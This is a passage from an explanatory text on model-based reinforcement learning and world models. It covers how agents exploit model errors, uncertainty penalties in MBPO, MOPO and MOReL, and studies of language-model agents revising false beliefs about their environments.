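An agent that keeps acting in the real environment can correct its overestimate of a state by visiting that state. In Janner and colleagues' algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), the agent repeatedly acts, adds the results to its data, retrains the model and improves its policy on simulated experience. If the Doom agent had tried to extinguish a fireball in the real game, the fireball would have hit it, and a retrained simulator would have included that outcome. One round of data collection and training was enough for Take Cover, but Ha and Schmidhuber recommend repeating the process for harder tasks, where random play leaves much of the world unexplored.

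As with the pump, this loop corrects optimistic errors much better than pessimistic ones. It also assumes that the agent survives the visit.

In offline learning, the agent trains on a fixed set of records and cannot act until training is over, so its own experience cannot correct the model. Designers use it where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, as in driving or health care. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, point out that model errors that lead to useful exploration online can be harmful offline, because nothing the agent does during training will expose them.

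Online, MBPO learned to control a simulated four-legged "ant" as well in 300,000 real steps as the model-free algorithm SAC did in 3 million. Yu and colleagues then ran MBPO offline on standard data sets for simulated robots, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets about 0 and an expert about 100. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, MBPO scored 9.7 when half the data came from an expert, while copying the recorded actions scored 35.8.

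Even so, a learned model was usually better than none. MBPO beat SAC on 11 of the 12 offline data sets, although neither algorithm was designed for offline use.

### Ensembles and short simulated runs

One of MBPO's two defences against exploitation is an ensemble, a group of networks that each train on a different random resample of the data. Each network predicts a probability distribution for the next state, to account for randomness in the environment. The networks' predictions also tend to differ where data are scarce.

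At every simulated step, MBPO picks one of its networks at random to make the prediction. If a one-step trick earns 10 in one of five networks and nothing in the others, its average reward is only 2. This random choice protects less well if all the networks make the same mistake, which can happen because their data has the same gaps.

MBPO's other defence is to keep simulated runs short. It simulates a few steps from states the agent has visited in the real environment, rather than whole episodes from the beginning, so a 1,000-step task doesn't need 1,000 accurate predictions in a row.

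Janner and colleagues derive a limit on how far this training can overrate a policy. For simulated runs of k steps and rewards of at most $r_{\max}$, it simplifies to

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the policy that collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error under the new policy. The starting states come from the old policy, and a longer run makes that matter less. But every simulated step adds model error. Going from k to k + 1 steps lowers the limit only if

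$$\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_m$$

With γ = 0.99 and $\epsilon_\pi$ = 0.1, the best rollout length is 69 steps if the model error is 0.05 and 11 steps if it is 0.09. If the error is 0.1 or more, the best length is zero, which means not using the model.

An earlier version of the bound always gave zero as the best number of simulated steps. It assumed that the model's error rises by twice the change in the policy, so a simulated step always did more harm than good. The measurements of how models generalise in practice gave Janner and colleagues a reason to use simulated steps.

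In practice, very short runs worked well. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule began with single-step runs and lengthened them to 15 steps during training. Using single-step runs throughout kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for runs of 200 steps, but the policy learned less well from them, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful.

Janner and colleagues also looked for exploitation directly by comparing a trained Hopper policy's returns in the model with its returns in the real environment. The two were highly correlated. Across their tasks, the models tended to underestimate the real returns, whereas exploitation would lead to overestimates. Exploitation is therefore a risk of long or unchecked use of a model, but it doesn't occur every time an agent trains on simulated data.

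Later work builds on this method. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, updates often use 5 to 20 simulated steps for each real one once the model is reliable enough. The real steps still serve as a check on the model's bias. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the simulated runs to an estimate of where the model is reliable, instead of fixing their length.

### Paying for uncertainty

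Since offline learning can't correct the model, Yu and colleagues made the agent more careful about where it relies on it. Their algorithm, MOPO, trains a policy in the learned model but with a lower reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The function u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes MOPO as one iteration of MBPO, run on a fixed data set with this penalty added.

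If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the penalised return of any policy is at most its real return, so a policy with a high penalised return also has a high real return. Yu and colleagues also prove that the chosen policy's real return is at least that of any other policy minus twice the other policy's penalty. The agent can therefore match the policy that collected the data as long as the model is accurate along that policy's path.

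The penalty can overcorrect, as it does for the machine that never fails in the model. At γ = 0.99, this machine's value is 100 in the model, but its true value is 50.25. Suppose u equals the model's true error, 0.01. With rewards between 0 and 1, the theory gives λ = γ/(1−γ) = 99. The penalty λu is then 0.99 per step, which reduces the machine's reward from 1 to 0.01 per step and its value from 100 to 1.

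| λ | Penalised value of the machine | Regret if the safe option pays 0.6 | Regret if the safe option pays 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.75 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | 10.25 |

If the safe option gives a reward of 0.6 per step, it is worth 60, and the penalty rightly keeps the agent off the machine. If it gives 0.4, it is worth 40, and the agent should use the machine. At λ = 99 the agent refuses this good but unfamiliar action, and loses slightly more than it would have lost by trusting the false model when the safe option gives 0.6.

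The penalty is too large because the reward lost in a failure is unknown, so the theory has to use the most that any state could be worth, 100. The actual loss is 50.25, and a penalty based on it, 0.4975 per step, would have given the machine's true value. Using 100 instead nearly doubles the penalty.

MOPO therefore leaves λ for the user to choose and replaces the ideal u with a rough measure, the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. This measure is not guaranteed to reflect the model's actual error. If every network predicts the same wrong outcome with a small standard deviation, the agent receives almost no penalty for relying on that prediction. Choosing a good λ may also require tests in the real environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

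In Yu and colleagues' tests, MOPO beat unpenalised MBPO on 11 of the 12 data sets. On the HalfCheetah data with expert runs, the penalty raised the score from 9.7 to 63.3. The exception was Hopper with similar data, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO 56.0 and plain copying 111.9. Too large a penalty or a poor model could have caused this, and the results varied a lot between random seeds.

The agent could still go beyond the behavior in the data when this was worthwhile. In one test, all the records showed HalfCheetah running, and the new task rewarded it for jumping as it ran. MOPO reached a return of 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode and 2,971 for MBPO. Another task required the ant to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MBPO almost completely failed, with a return of 14, compared with 2,531 for MOPO.

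### States from which there is no return

MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time, uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. If the model's uncertainty about an action is above the threshold, the simulated run moves to a bad state that it can never leave, so the policy learns to stay where the model is reliable.

This is close to giving the agent a dogmatic prior on purpose, except that the model predicts ruin when the agent departs from the data rather than from one particular policy. The prediction is usually false, but the designer has a reason for it, because no one knows what happens outside the data.

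Yu and colleagues suggest that a gradual penalty has an advantage when a few risky steps lead back to familiar ground. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 1 per step, worth 10 in total. Two unfamiliar steps, which pay nothing, lead to a familiar region that pays 2 per step, worth 20 from there on. With a penalty of 3 for each unfamiliar step, crossing is worth

$$-3 - 0.9 \times 3 + 0.81 \times 20 = 10.5$$

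so the agent crosses. If the first unfamiliar step instead ends in an absorbing state worth 0, it never does. Which agent is right depends on whether the crossing is safe, and neither of them has data on that.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

A robust planner keeps a set of models consistent with the data and scores each policy by its value in the worst of them, rather than subtracting a penalty. Suppose the data limit the machine's failure probability to between 0 and 0.02. At 0.02 the machine is worth 33.6, so the planner prefers a safe option worth 40, although the machine's true value is 50.25. If more data narrow the range to between 0 and 0.012, the worst value rises to 45.7 and the planner chooses the machine.

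Planning for the worst case in a set of models makes the agent cautious when data are scarce, as a penalty does. Unlike a penalty with a fixed weight λ, it adjusts to how bad a failure would be in each model. But if the true dynamics lie outside the set, the actual outcome may be worse than the set's worst case.

The planner can also look for the worst case of the difference in value between two policies. If it takes a separate worst case for each policy, it may compare them using two models that can't both be true. For example, a robot's battery draining faster than expected may lower the value of both routes to a charger by the same amount, so the same route is still better.

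### World-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Neural world models have since spread well beyond simple games. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, traces one influential line from PlaNet, which planned from raw images with a learned model, to the Dreamer agents, which train their policies on large numbers of imagined runs. DayDreamer applied this approach to physical robots. Other systems predict where objects will be in traffic or generate interactive scenes.

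*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports success on real robots with offline training. It uses a version of MOPO that penalises uncertain imagined steps and limits how much the policy changes in each update.

The survey still lists exploitation among the basic dangers, since optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. It separates three ways of using a world model, and the same error affects each differently. A planner that consults the model before every action stays exposed to its errors for as long as it runs. A policy trained on experience generated by the model may no longer use the model, but it can keep behaviour it learned from the model's errors.

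The third use is evaluation, where developers run a policy in a world model to see how well or how safely it behaves. This works only if the world model is sufficiently independent of the policy. The controller trained in the Doom simulator at τ = 0.5 would have scored 2,060 out of 2,100 if evaluated there, but it played the actual game no better than chance.

*Towards Safe World Models* also cautions that improved capabilities don't by themselves show that these models are safer. A model can generate a convincing video of the future and still get cause and effect wrong.

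### Trusting a model for one comparison

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, don't ask whether a world model is accurate in general. They ask whether it is accurate enough to justify replacing one particular behaviour with another. The agent has a reference behaviour, and the model proposes a change. The agent accepts the change only if

$$S - B - \xi > 0$$

where S is the predicted gain, B is a limit on how far the model's error could distort that gain, and ξ allows for error in estimating S, for example from too few simulated runs. If the gain is promising but B is too large, the agent gathers more evidence about the model. Otherwise it keeps the reference behaviour.

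The same model can pass this test in one comparison and fail it in another. The model in which the machine never fails overvalues the machine by 49.75. If the safe option is worth 60, the predicted gain from switching to the machine is 40, which is less than the possible error, so the agent keeps the safe option. If the safe option is worth 40, the predicted gain is 60, which is more than the possible error, and the agent rightly switches.

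B is hard to find. One of Zhu and colleagues' methods compares predicted and true gains in a set of past cases and sets B so that the error exceeds it in at most, say, 5% of new cases. This holds only if the new cases resemble the past ones, and they may not when an optimiser searches for the highest predicted gains. The 5% is also a share of all proposed changes, so if the agent accepts only a tenth of them, up to half of those it accepts could be harmful.

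Another method stays valid even if the agent chooses its comparisons after seeing the evidence, but it suits only small tasks because it requires samples of every action in every state. In a task with 16 states, four actions, 12 steps and rewards of at most 1 per step, the highest possible return is 12. With 1,000 samples of each action in each state, the basic formula requires a predicted gain of about 13, which exceeds that maximum. With 100,000 samples each, or 6.4 million in all, the required gain falls to about 1.3.

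Zhu and colleagues also prove that watching an agent fail, for any number of episodes, may not reveal whether its planner or its world model was at fault, because the answer can depend on actions the agent never took. In 400 pairs of small test worlds built with this property, guesses from passive records were right 50.25% of the time, and targeted tests of the untried action raised this to 100%. In a wider test with 11,520 requests, their rule cut harmful use of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%.

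They then tried the rule on language models that call software tools. A separate world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, proposed revisions to each call and predicted their consequences. The table gives success rates on three benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model:

| Rule | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the world model | 69.1% | 65.0% | 56.3% |
| Always follow it | 22.5% | 66.7% | 63.2% |
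| Pessimistic acceptance | 41.6% | 94.3% | 90.9% |
| Dual-Frontier | 78.1% | 98.6% | 98.1% |

When the agent always followed the world model, it lost two thirds of its successes on BFCL v4 and improved slightly on the other two benchmarks. With Qwen3-8B, another small model, the same policy lowered success on all three. Dual-Frontier did best in every case.

Some of these gains are large enough to warrant caution. On API-Bank, every rule chose between the same two options, the agent's own call and a proposed revision. For Dual-Frontier to reach 98.6%, the revisions must have fixed at least 96% of the agent's failures, but they must also have spoiled about half of its successes. A good filter is unusually valuable with a world model like that, and may help much less with others. The paper is still under review, and its tool-use tests rely on a calibrated estimate of the error, without the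 samples of every state and action that the stronger guarantee requires.

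## Language-model agents with false assumptions about their environment

A language-model agent can have a false transition model even if nobody built one for it. The language model learns from its pretraining text what usually happens when people open fridges, heat chemicals or turn keys, and the agent then acts on those expectations in environments where they may be wrong. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents a way to test and replace their expectations as they worked. On a set of household tasks, success rose from 42.54% to 66.42% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.78% to 76.12% with GPT-5.4, though corrected beliefs may not account for the whole gain.

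### Predictions without a table

A language model acts as an implicit transition model. Given a description of a kitchen and an action, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, including every description of what happens next. But it has no row of numbers that anyone could read or edit, as the pump agent had for running fast. Rewording the prompt can change its prediction, and there are no imagined counts to show how strong an expectation is. Its weights usually stay fixed while the agent works, so new evidence can affect the agent only through the text in its prompt or through software around the model.

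The language model gives every continuation some probability, so exact zeros aren't the difficulty. But the EvoBelief tests ran it at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next piece of text. An outcome slightly less probable than the top one may then never appear in its predictions, much as the Doom simulator never killed a player whose chance of death was 40%.

An agent's prediction of the next state can also depend on its plan. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, studied models that write both in the same passage of reasoning, so the prediction reflects what the model already plans to do. By contrast, a standalone simulator needs only a state and an action to predict the next state.

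In an unfamiliar environment, a language model may fail before it predicts anything, because it can't read the present state. Chen and colleagues measured familiarity by perplexity, which is higher when the model is more uncertain about the text. Each cell in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, can hold one of seven symbols, so a model that guessed evenly among them would have a perplexity of 7. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had a perplexity of 163.9 on the boards and 6.0 on ordinary descriptions of a household.

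After reinforcement learning with rewards alone, the model solved 25.6% of Sokoban puzzles. Adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals to each board raised this to 52.7%, and first training the model to predict next states raised it further, to 59.8%. On FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid with holes in it, the figures were 22.1%, 27.6% and 70.9%. Most of the gain on Sokoban therefore came from the coordinates, which made the state readable, while most of the gain on FrozenLake came from learning the transitions.

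Training on rewards alone also made the Sokoban agent's behavior less varied. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 16.3% to 25.6%, but the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded fell from 47.3% to 34.0%.

### How EvoBelief revises a prediction

EvoBelief leaves the language model unchanged and stores what the agent learns as separate rules. Each rule gives the result of an action under a particular condition. Before each action, the language model predicts the results of the candidate actions without access to the rules. If the real result contradicts the prediction, the program forms one or more hypotheses about why. It also forms hypotheses about unknowns that would change the agent's next move.

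A new hypothesis can prompt an experiment but can't yet guide the agent's plans. The program fixes in advance which results would support the hypothesis and which would count against it. Ordinary play may provide the test, or the program may use some of the agent's limited actions to run one. In most of the environments, a hypothesis becomes a rule once it has support from at least two episodes and two different objects. At least one piece of that support must be independent of any decision the hypothesis influenced.

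When a later result contradicts a rule, the program narrows the rule to the cases its remaining evidence covers. If too little evidence remains, the rule loses its influence but can regain it. The program retires a rule when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

In one household task, an agent had to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet. It was holding the mug at a countertop, across the kitchen from the fridge. Frozen WM, a control version with no learned rules, predicted that the command to cool the mug would work from there. The command had no effect, and the agent still hadn't recovered when it reached the limit of 50 decisions. EvoBelief had already learned from a piece of bread, and confirmed with a lettuce, that cooling works only at the open fridge. It walked to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions.

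Once a rule qualifies, it overrides the language model's prediction, no matter how confident that prediction was, whereas a Dirichlet learner with a confident prior might need thousands of observations to overcome that prior.

### Planning with an uncorrected model

The mug task comes from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a home, where Wang and colleagues ran 134 tasks. They also ran 90 episodes of ScienceWorld, in which agents carry out elementary science experiments. The table gives success rates for agents without a memory of earlier episodes in their prompts:

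| Method | ALFWorld, Haiku 4.5 | ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | ScienceWorld, Haiku 4.5 | ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (no lookahead) | 33.58% | 46.27% | 55.56% | 41.11% |
| ITP-I (imagines futures with a fixed model) | 29.85% | 39.55% | 42.22% | 36.67% |
| Frozen WM | 42.54% | 44.78% | 46.67% | 53.33% |
| WorldEvolver (updates its model during play) | 35.07% | 61.94% | 52.22% | 65.56% |
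| EvoBelief | 66.42% | 76.12% | 64.44% | 71.11% |

Looking ahead with a fixed model often made the agent worse. ITP-I did worse than ReAct in all four columns, whether or not the agents had a memory. Frozen WM beat ReAct in two columns and lost in two, once by only two tasks out of 134. Each agent attempted each task once, so chance could explain some of the smaller gaps.

Frozen WM's weakness comes from using the same language model to draft an action and predict its result. If a false assumption leads the model to draft an action that won't work, the same assumption also leads it to predict that the action will work.

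A perfect simulator may not be enough either. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Qian and colleagues in which language-model agents had access to a simulator of the true dynamics. The agents often didn't consult it when it would have helped, or misused its results, and some did worse when they had to use it.

Memory can supply some of the same corrections as rules. When each agent's prompt included up to four relevant transitions from earlier episodes, EvoBelief's lead over Frozen WM on ALFWorld shrank from 23.9 to 11.2 percentage points with Haiku 4.5 and from 31.3 to 21.6 with GPT-5.4. With memory and GPT-5.4, WorldEvolver reached 72.39% and EvoBelief 76.87%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

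### Keys that stop working

Wang and colleagues then changed the dynamics without telling the agent. In their version of MiniGrid, a simple grid world, the agent has 24 steps to open a locked door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but never works, the blue one works for the first 20 episodes, and the green one works for the next 20.

In one version of the task, nothing else is unusual. In another, the agent can lift the box only if the door is shut and its hands are empty. In a third, the key only unlocks the door, and the agent must then open it with empty hands. All these tests used Haiku 4.5.

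| Task | Frozen WM, before and after the switch | EvoBelief, before and after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Only the key is unexpected | 48%, 50% | 83%, 78% |
| Box needs a shut door and empty hands | 0%, 0% | 62%, 95% |
| Door needs a second, empty-handed step | 2%, 0% | 78%, 82% |

The agents without learned rules sometimes showed clear inertia. In one episode of the third task, the ReAct agent unlocked the door on its fifteenth step, saw that it was still shut, and spent all its remaining steps trying to walk through it.

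EvoBelief recovered in a few episodes. In one run, the rule about the blue key failed in episodes 21 and 22. Two contradictions in separate episodes were enough for the program to set aside the evidence from before the switch. The agent succeeded again in episode 24, and in episode 26 it confirmed a new rule about the green key. A learner that only added up successes and failures would have needed about 20 failures with the blue key to cancel 20 successes.

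Discarding old evidence this quickly is safe here because the grid world is deterministic. In a noisy environment, two unlucky results could lead the agent to discard a good rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that random effects would require statistical tests instead of fixed counts.

The two harder tasks in the table use random seeds from development, but EvoBelief's advantage held on fresh seeds for the same tasks, where it solved 69.6% of episodes, compared with 1.3% for Frozen WM. With every colour and room renamed as well, it solved 80.8%, compared with 7.1%.

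### Laws that the language model couldn't know

DiscoveryWorld, a simulated laboratory for scientific discovery, has tasks whose answers an agent can't know from pretraining. In its Reactor Lab, a reactor starts only if the agent tunes it to within 2 Hz of a target frequency. A formula relates that frequency to one property of a crystal, and its coefficients vary between instances. In one instance, EvoBelief tested competing formulas and settled on one in which the frequency is about 105 times the temperature reading plus 96. It predicted 1,966 Hz for a crystal it hadn't yet tried, and the reactor started at that frequency.

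With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief completed 10 of the 12 normal instances and 7 of the 12 harder ones. ReAct, WorldEvolver and DiscoveryWorld's own hypothesis-testing agent completed none. Wang and colleagues also gave a version of EvoBelief a law from other instances and did not let it run experiments. That version identified the right variable but not the coefficients, and completed none of its ten instances.

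EvoBelief still did poorly with noisy readings. In five of the 24 instances, the relevant property was a radiation reading with a random background, and EvoBelief failed all five.

In a second set of tasks, the agent had to learn which soil nutrients make a planted seed grow. An early version of EvoBelief found the right rule but discarded it when nothing grew, because it couldn't see that some plots had no seed. Partly for this reason, it completed none of its six instances. The revised version counts a lack of growth against a rule only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough. It completed 75% of normal instances and 83% of harder ones, compared with 50% and 75% for the best baseline. With 12 instances of each kind, these differences could be due to chance.

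### Corrected beliefs or added machinery?

EvoBelief has a planner, an experimenter and a set of stored rules, and Frozen WM has none of them, so the main comparison tests the whole system.

The MiniGrid tests partly separate the effects of the system's parts. On the two harder tasks, the full system solved 79.2% of episodes. It solved only 0.4%, the same as Frozen WM, when it kept the planner but had no learned rules, and also when it ran no experiments. The planner needs the learned rules in order to plan, and the system needs experiments to confirm those rules.

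On another set of seeds, the program learned and confirmed rules as usual but never carried out the plans it made from them. It still solved 57.1% of episodes, compared with 69.6% for the full system. Most of the gain on MiniGrid therefore seems to come from the experiments, in which the agent picks up keys and opens doors while testing hypotheses. These experiments often left it only a step or two from the box.

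In ScienceWorld, too, the agent relied mostly on experiments. With GPT-5.4 and no memory, it took 424 experimental steps and made only 14 decisions under confirmed rules.

ALFWorld is the better test of corrected beliefs because EvoBelief ran no experiments there. On 1,500 new transitions, the rules raised Haiku 4.5's share of exactly correct predictions from 65.7% to 76.1%. Wang and colleagues report that success improved most on tasks where the language model had the procedure wrong, such as cooling and heating.

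However, the rules about those procedures changed few decisions. With GPT-5.4 and no memory, the rules changed 304 decisions in total. Of these, 254 came from two rules about what happens when the agent goes to a place, such as that it will see what is there, and only 18 came from the rules for cleaning, heating and cooling. A few corrections like the one with the mug can determine whether a task succeeds, but the planner may also have helped by searching the house more systematically.

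A cleaner experiment would run the planner twice, first with the language model's own assumptions written as rules, and then with only the false ones replaced. The difference between the two runs would isolate the value of the corrections.

### When a hidden rule changes

EvoBelief has special machinery for finding and revising rules. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this without it, using little more than a calculator and a way to ask for evidence. In each of 256 scenarios, from areas such as finance and healthcare, the agent sees cases described by eight numbers and chooses one of four actions for each. A hidden rule based on some of the numbers determines which action is best. About halfway through, the rule changes without notice: one number stops mattering, another starts to matter in its place, and the effect of a third reverses.

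Before each batch of eight cases, the agent can invent up to 16 cases and see how every action would do. In the table, a decision score of 0 matches random choice and 100 is perfect. The last column shows how well the agent identified what had changed, also out of 100.

| Model | Decision score | Distinct test cases | Identifying the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 63.7 |
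| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 13 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 8 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 5 | 6.3 |

The scores of the six models that had learned something before the change dropped by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it. None fully recovered by the end. Agents described the same rule before and after the change in 36.3% of the episodes that allowed a comparison, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 65.6% of its own.

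A lack of evidence could also explain this apparent stubbornness. After the change, GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one of its earlier test cases per episode on average, so it had few direct comparisons that could reveal a difference. When the agents could keep the results of completed cases in view, their scores rose by an average of 9.4 points. When they were forced to run more tests, their scores fell by an average of 2.0 points. Wang, Lai and colleagues suspect that the agents choose uninformative tests, but didn't measure this directly.

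Three people rated 40 of the scenarios for plausibility but didn't play them, so that study provides no human score for comparison.

### Unfamiliar games and human players

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compare agents with people on 20 text-based games they wrote, whose rules are new or contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. The player has to discover the rules over five or ten episodes. The rules stay the same throughout, unlike the rule in AdaExploreBench, but in half of the games the characters, objects or layout change between episodes.

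They tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in a common harness called OpenCode. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. The table shows some of the results, with scores adjusted to a common scale:

| Player | Best episode | Average episode |
|---|---|---|
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
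| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Five best humans in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best humans reach higher peak scores than any agent, but the human figure is the best of more than 20 people in each game, while each agent's figure is an average of three runs. Opus 5.5 beat the average of the five best people on peak score, and it beat the best person on average score. The strongest recent models can therefore learn rules that contradict what they would expect from pretraining.

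GPT-5.6 Sol gained 17.3 points in its best episodes when it moved from OpenCode to Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Since the harness can matter this much, a large gain for the system around EvoBelief's language model wouldn't by itself show that the model's beliefs had been the main problem.

Agents repeated themselves more than the three best humans did. In the games that stayed the same from one episode to the next, the average similarity between consecutive action sequences was 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for those humans. After a drop in score, the humans' next attempt beat all their earlier ones in 33% of cases, compared with 22% for agents.

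An Opus 5 agent played a game about combining ingredients to make gems, using EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions between episodes. After one combination failed, the new instructions told the agent to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. This pessimistic error persists because the agent avoids the actions that would disprove it. The pump agent's belief about running fast persists for the same reason.

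An agent that keeps the full record of earlier play, instead of a summary, can reconsider such a conclusion. With Kimi K3, keeping the full record gave the highest peak score of the six methods that Li and colleagues compared outside OpenCode. With Opus 5, EvoTest scored higher than the full record, at 66.1 against 60.9.

Some failures were not caused by false beliefs. In a game about an inn, an Opus 5 agent correctly stated which rooms were dangerous for which guests, but it assigned the rooms one at a time without planning ahead and had no safe room left for a later guest.

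### Do language models cling to their priors?

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how language models' beliefs change as data arrive and found that the models readily gave up their earlier beliefs. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, all older than the leading models in Li and colleagues' games. In each of ten rounds, the model chose a batch of experiments, such as combinations of ligand, solvent and temperature, and received results from an existing data set. A second language model read the first model's reasoning and estimated how likely the first model thought each option was to be in the best combination.

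A rational agent can't predict the direction of its own next change of belief, because if it could, it would already have made the change. If p is its present probability and p′ the next one, the expected value of p′ is therefore p, and it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p'-p)^2\big] = p(1-p) - \mathbb{E}\big[p'(1-p')\big]$$

The left side is the expected movement of the belief and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. Suppose a belief goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5. The movement is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, but the uncertainty hasn't fallen. One such reversal can happen by chance, but if movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty on average, the agent is overreacting. If an agent clings to its prior, its belief moves too little.

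All five models changed their beliefs too much, whether the prompt named the chemicals, hid their names or disguised the task as a choice among everyday objects. Their beliefs shifted about three times as far after the first batch of results as they did later.

Errors in measuring the beliefs could create the same pattern, because an estimate that is too high by chance tends to be lower next time. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found overreaction, so the finding depends on that correction being large enough.

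The models' choices nevertheless looked like inertia. Exploration came up in 92% of the models' reasoning, but they kept proposing candidates close to those they had already tested. Akke and colleagues attribute this to the earlier results in the prompt. When they removed those results and let the model learn only through a statistical tool, it explored about as much as Thompson sampling, although this didn't clearly improve its performance. An observer who saw only the models' choices could easily have attributed them to a confident prior.

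Akke and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study by He and colleagues, in which language models drifted back towards their first opinions while forecasting events and reviewing papers. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the models in He's study kept reasoning without new data, while those in the biochemical study received new results in every round.

The behavior of the agents in AdaExploreBench that described the same rule before and after it changed is also consistent with the biochemical finding. They had to find evidence of the change themselves, and an agent can overreact to the results it sees but fail to look for the results it needs. Overreaction can even cause inertia, as it did for the agent that gave up on many gem combinations after one failure.

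The averages can also hide a fixed aversion to a particular option. In one reaction, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand, with or without reasoning or tools. Like the pump agent, a model that avoids an option gets few results that could correct its aversion.
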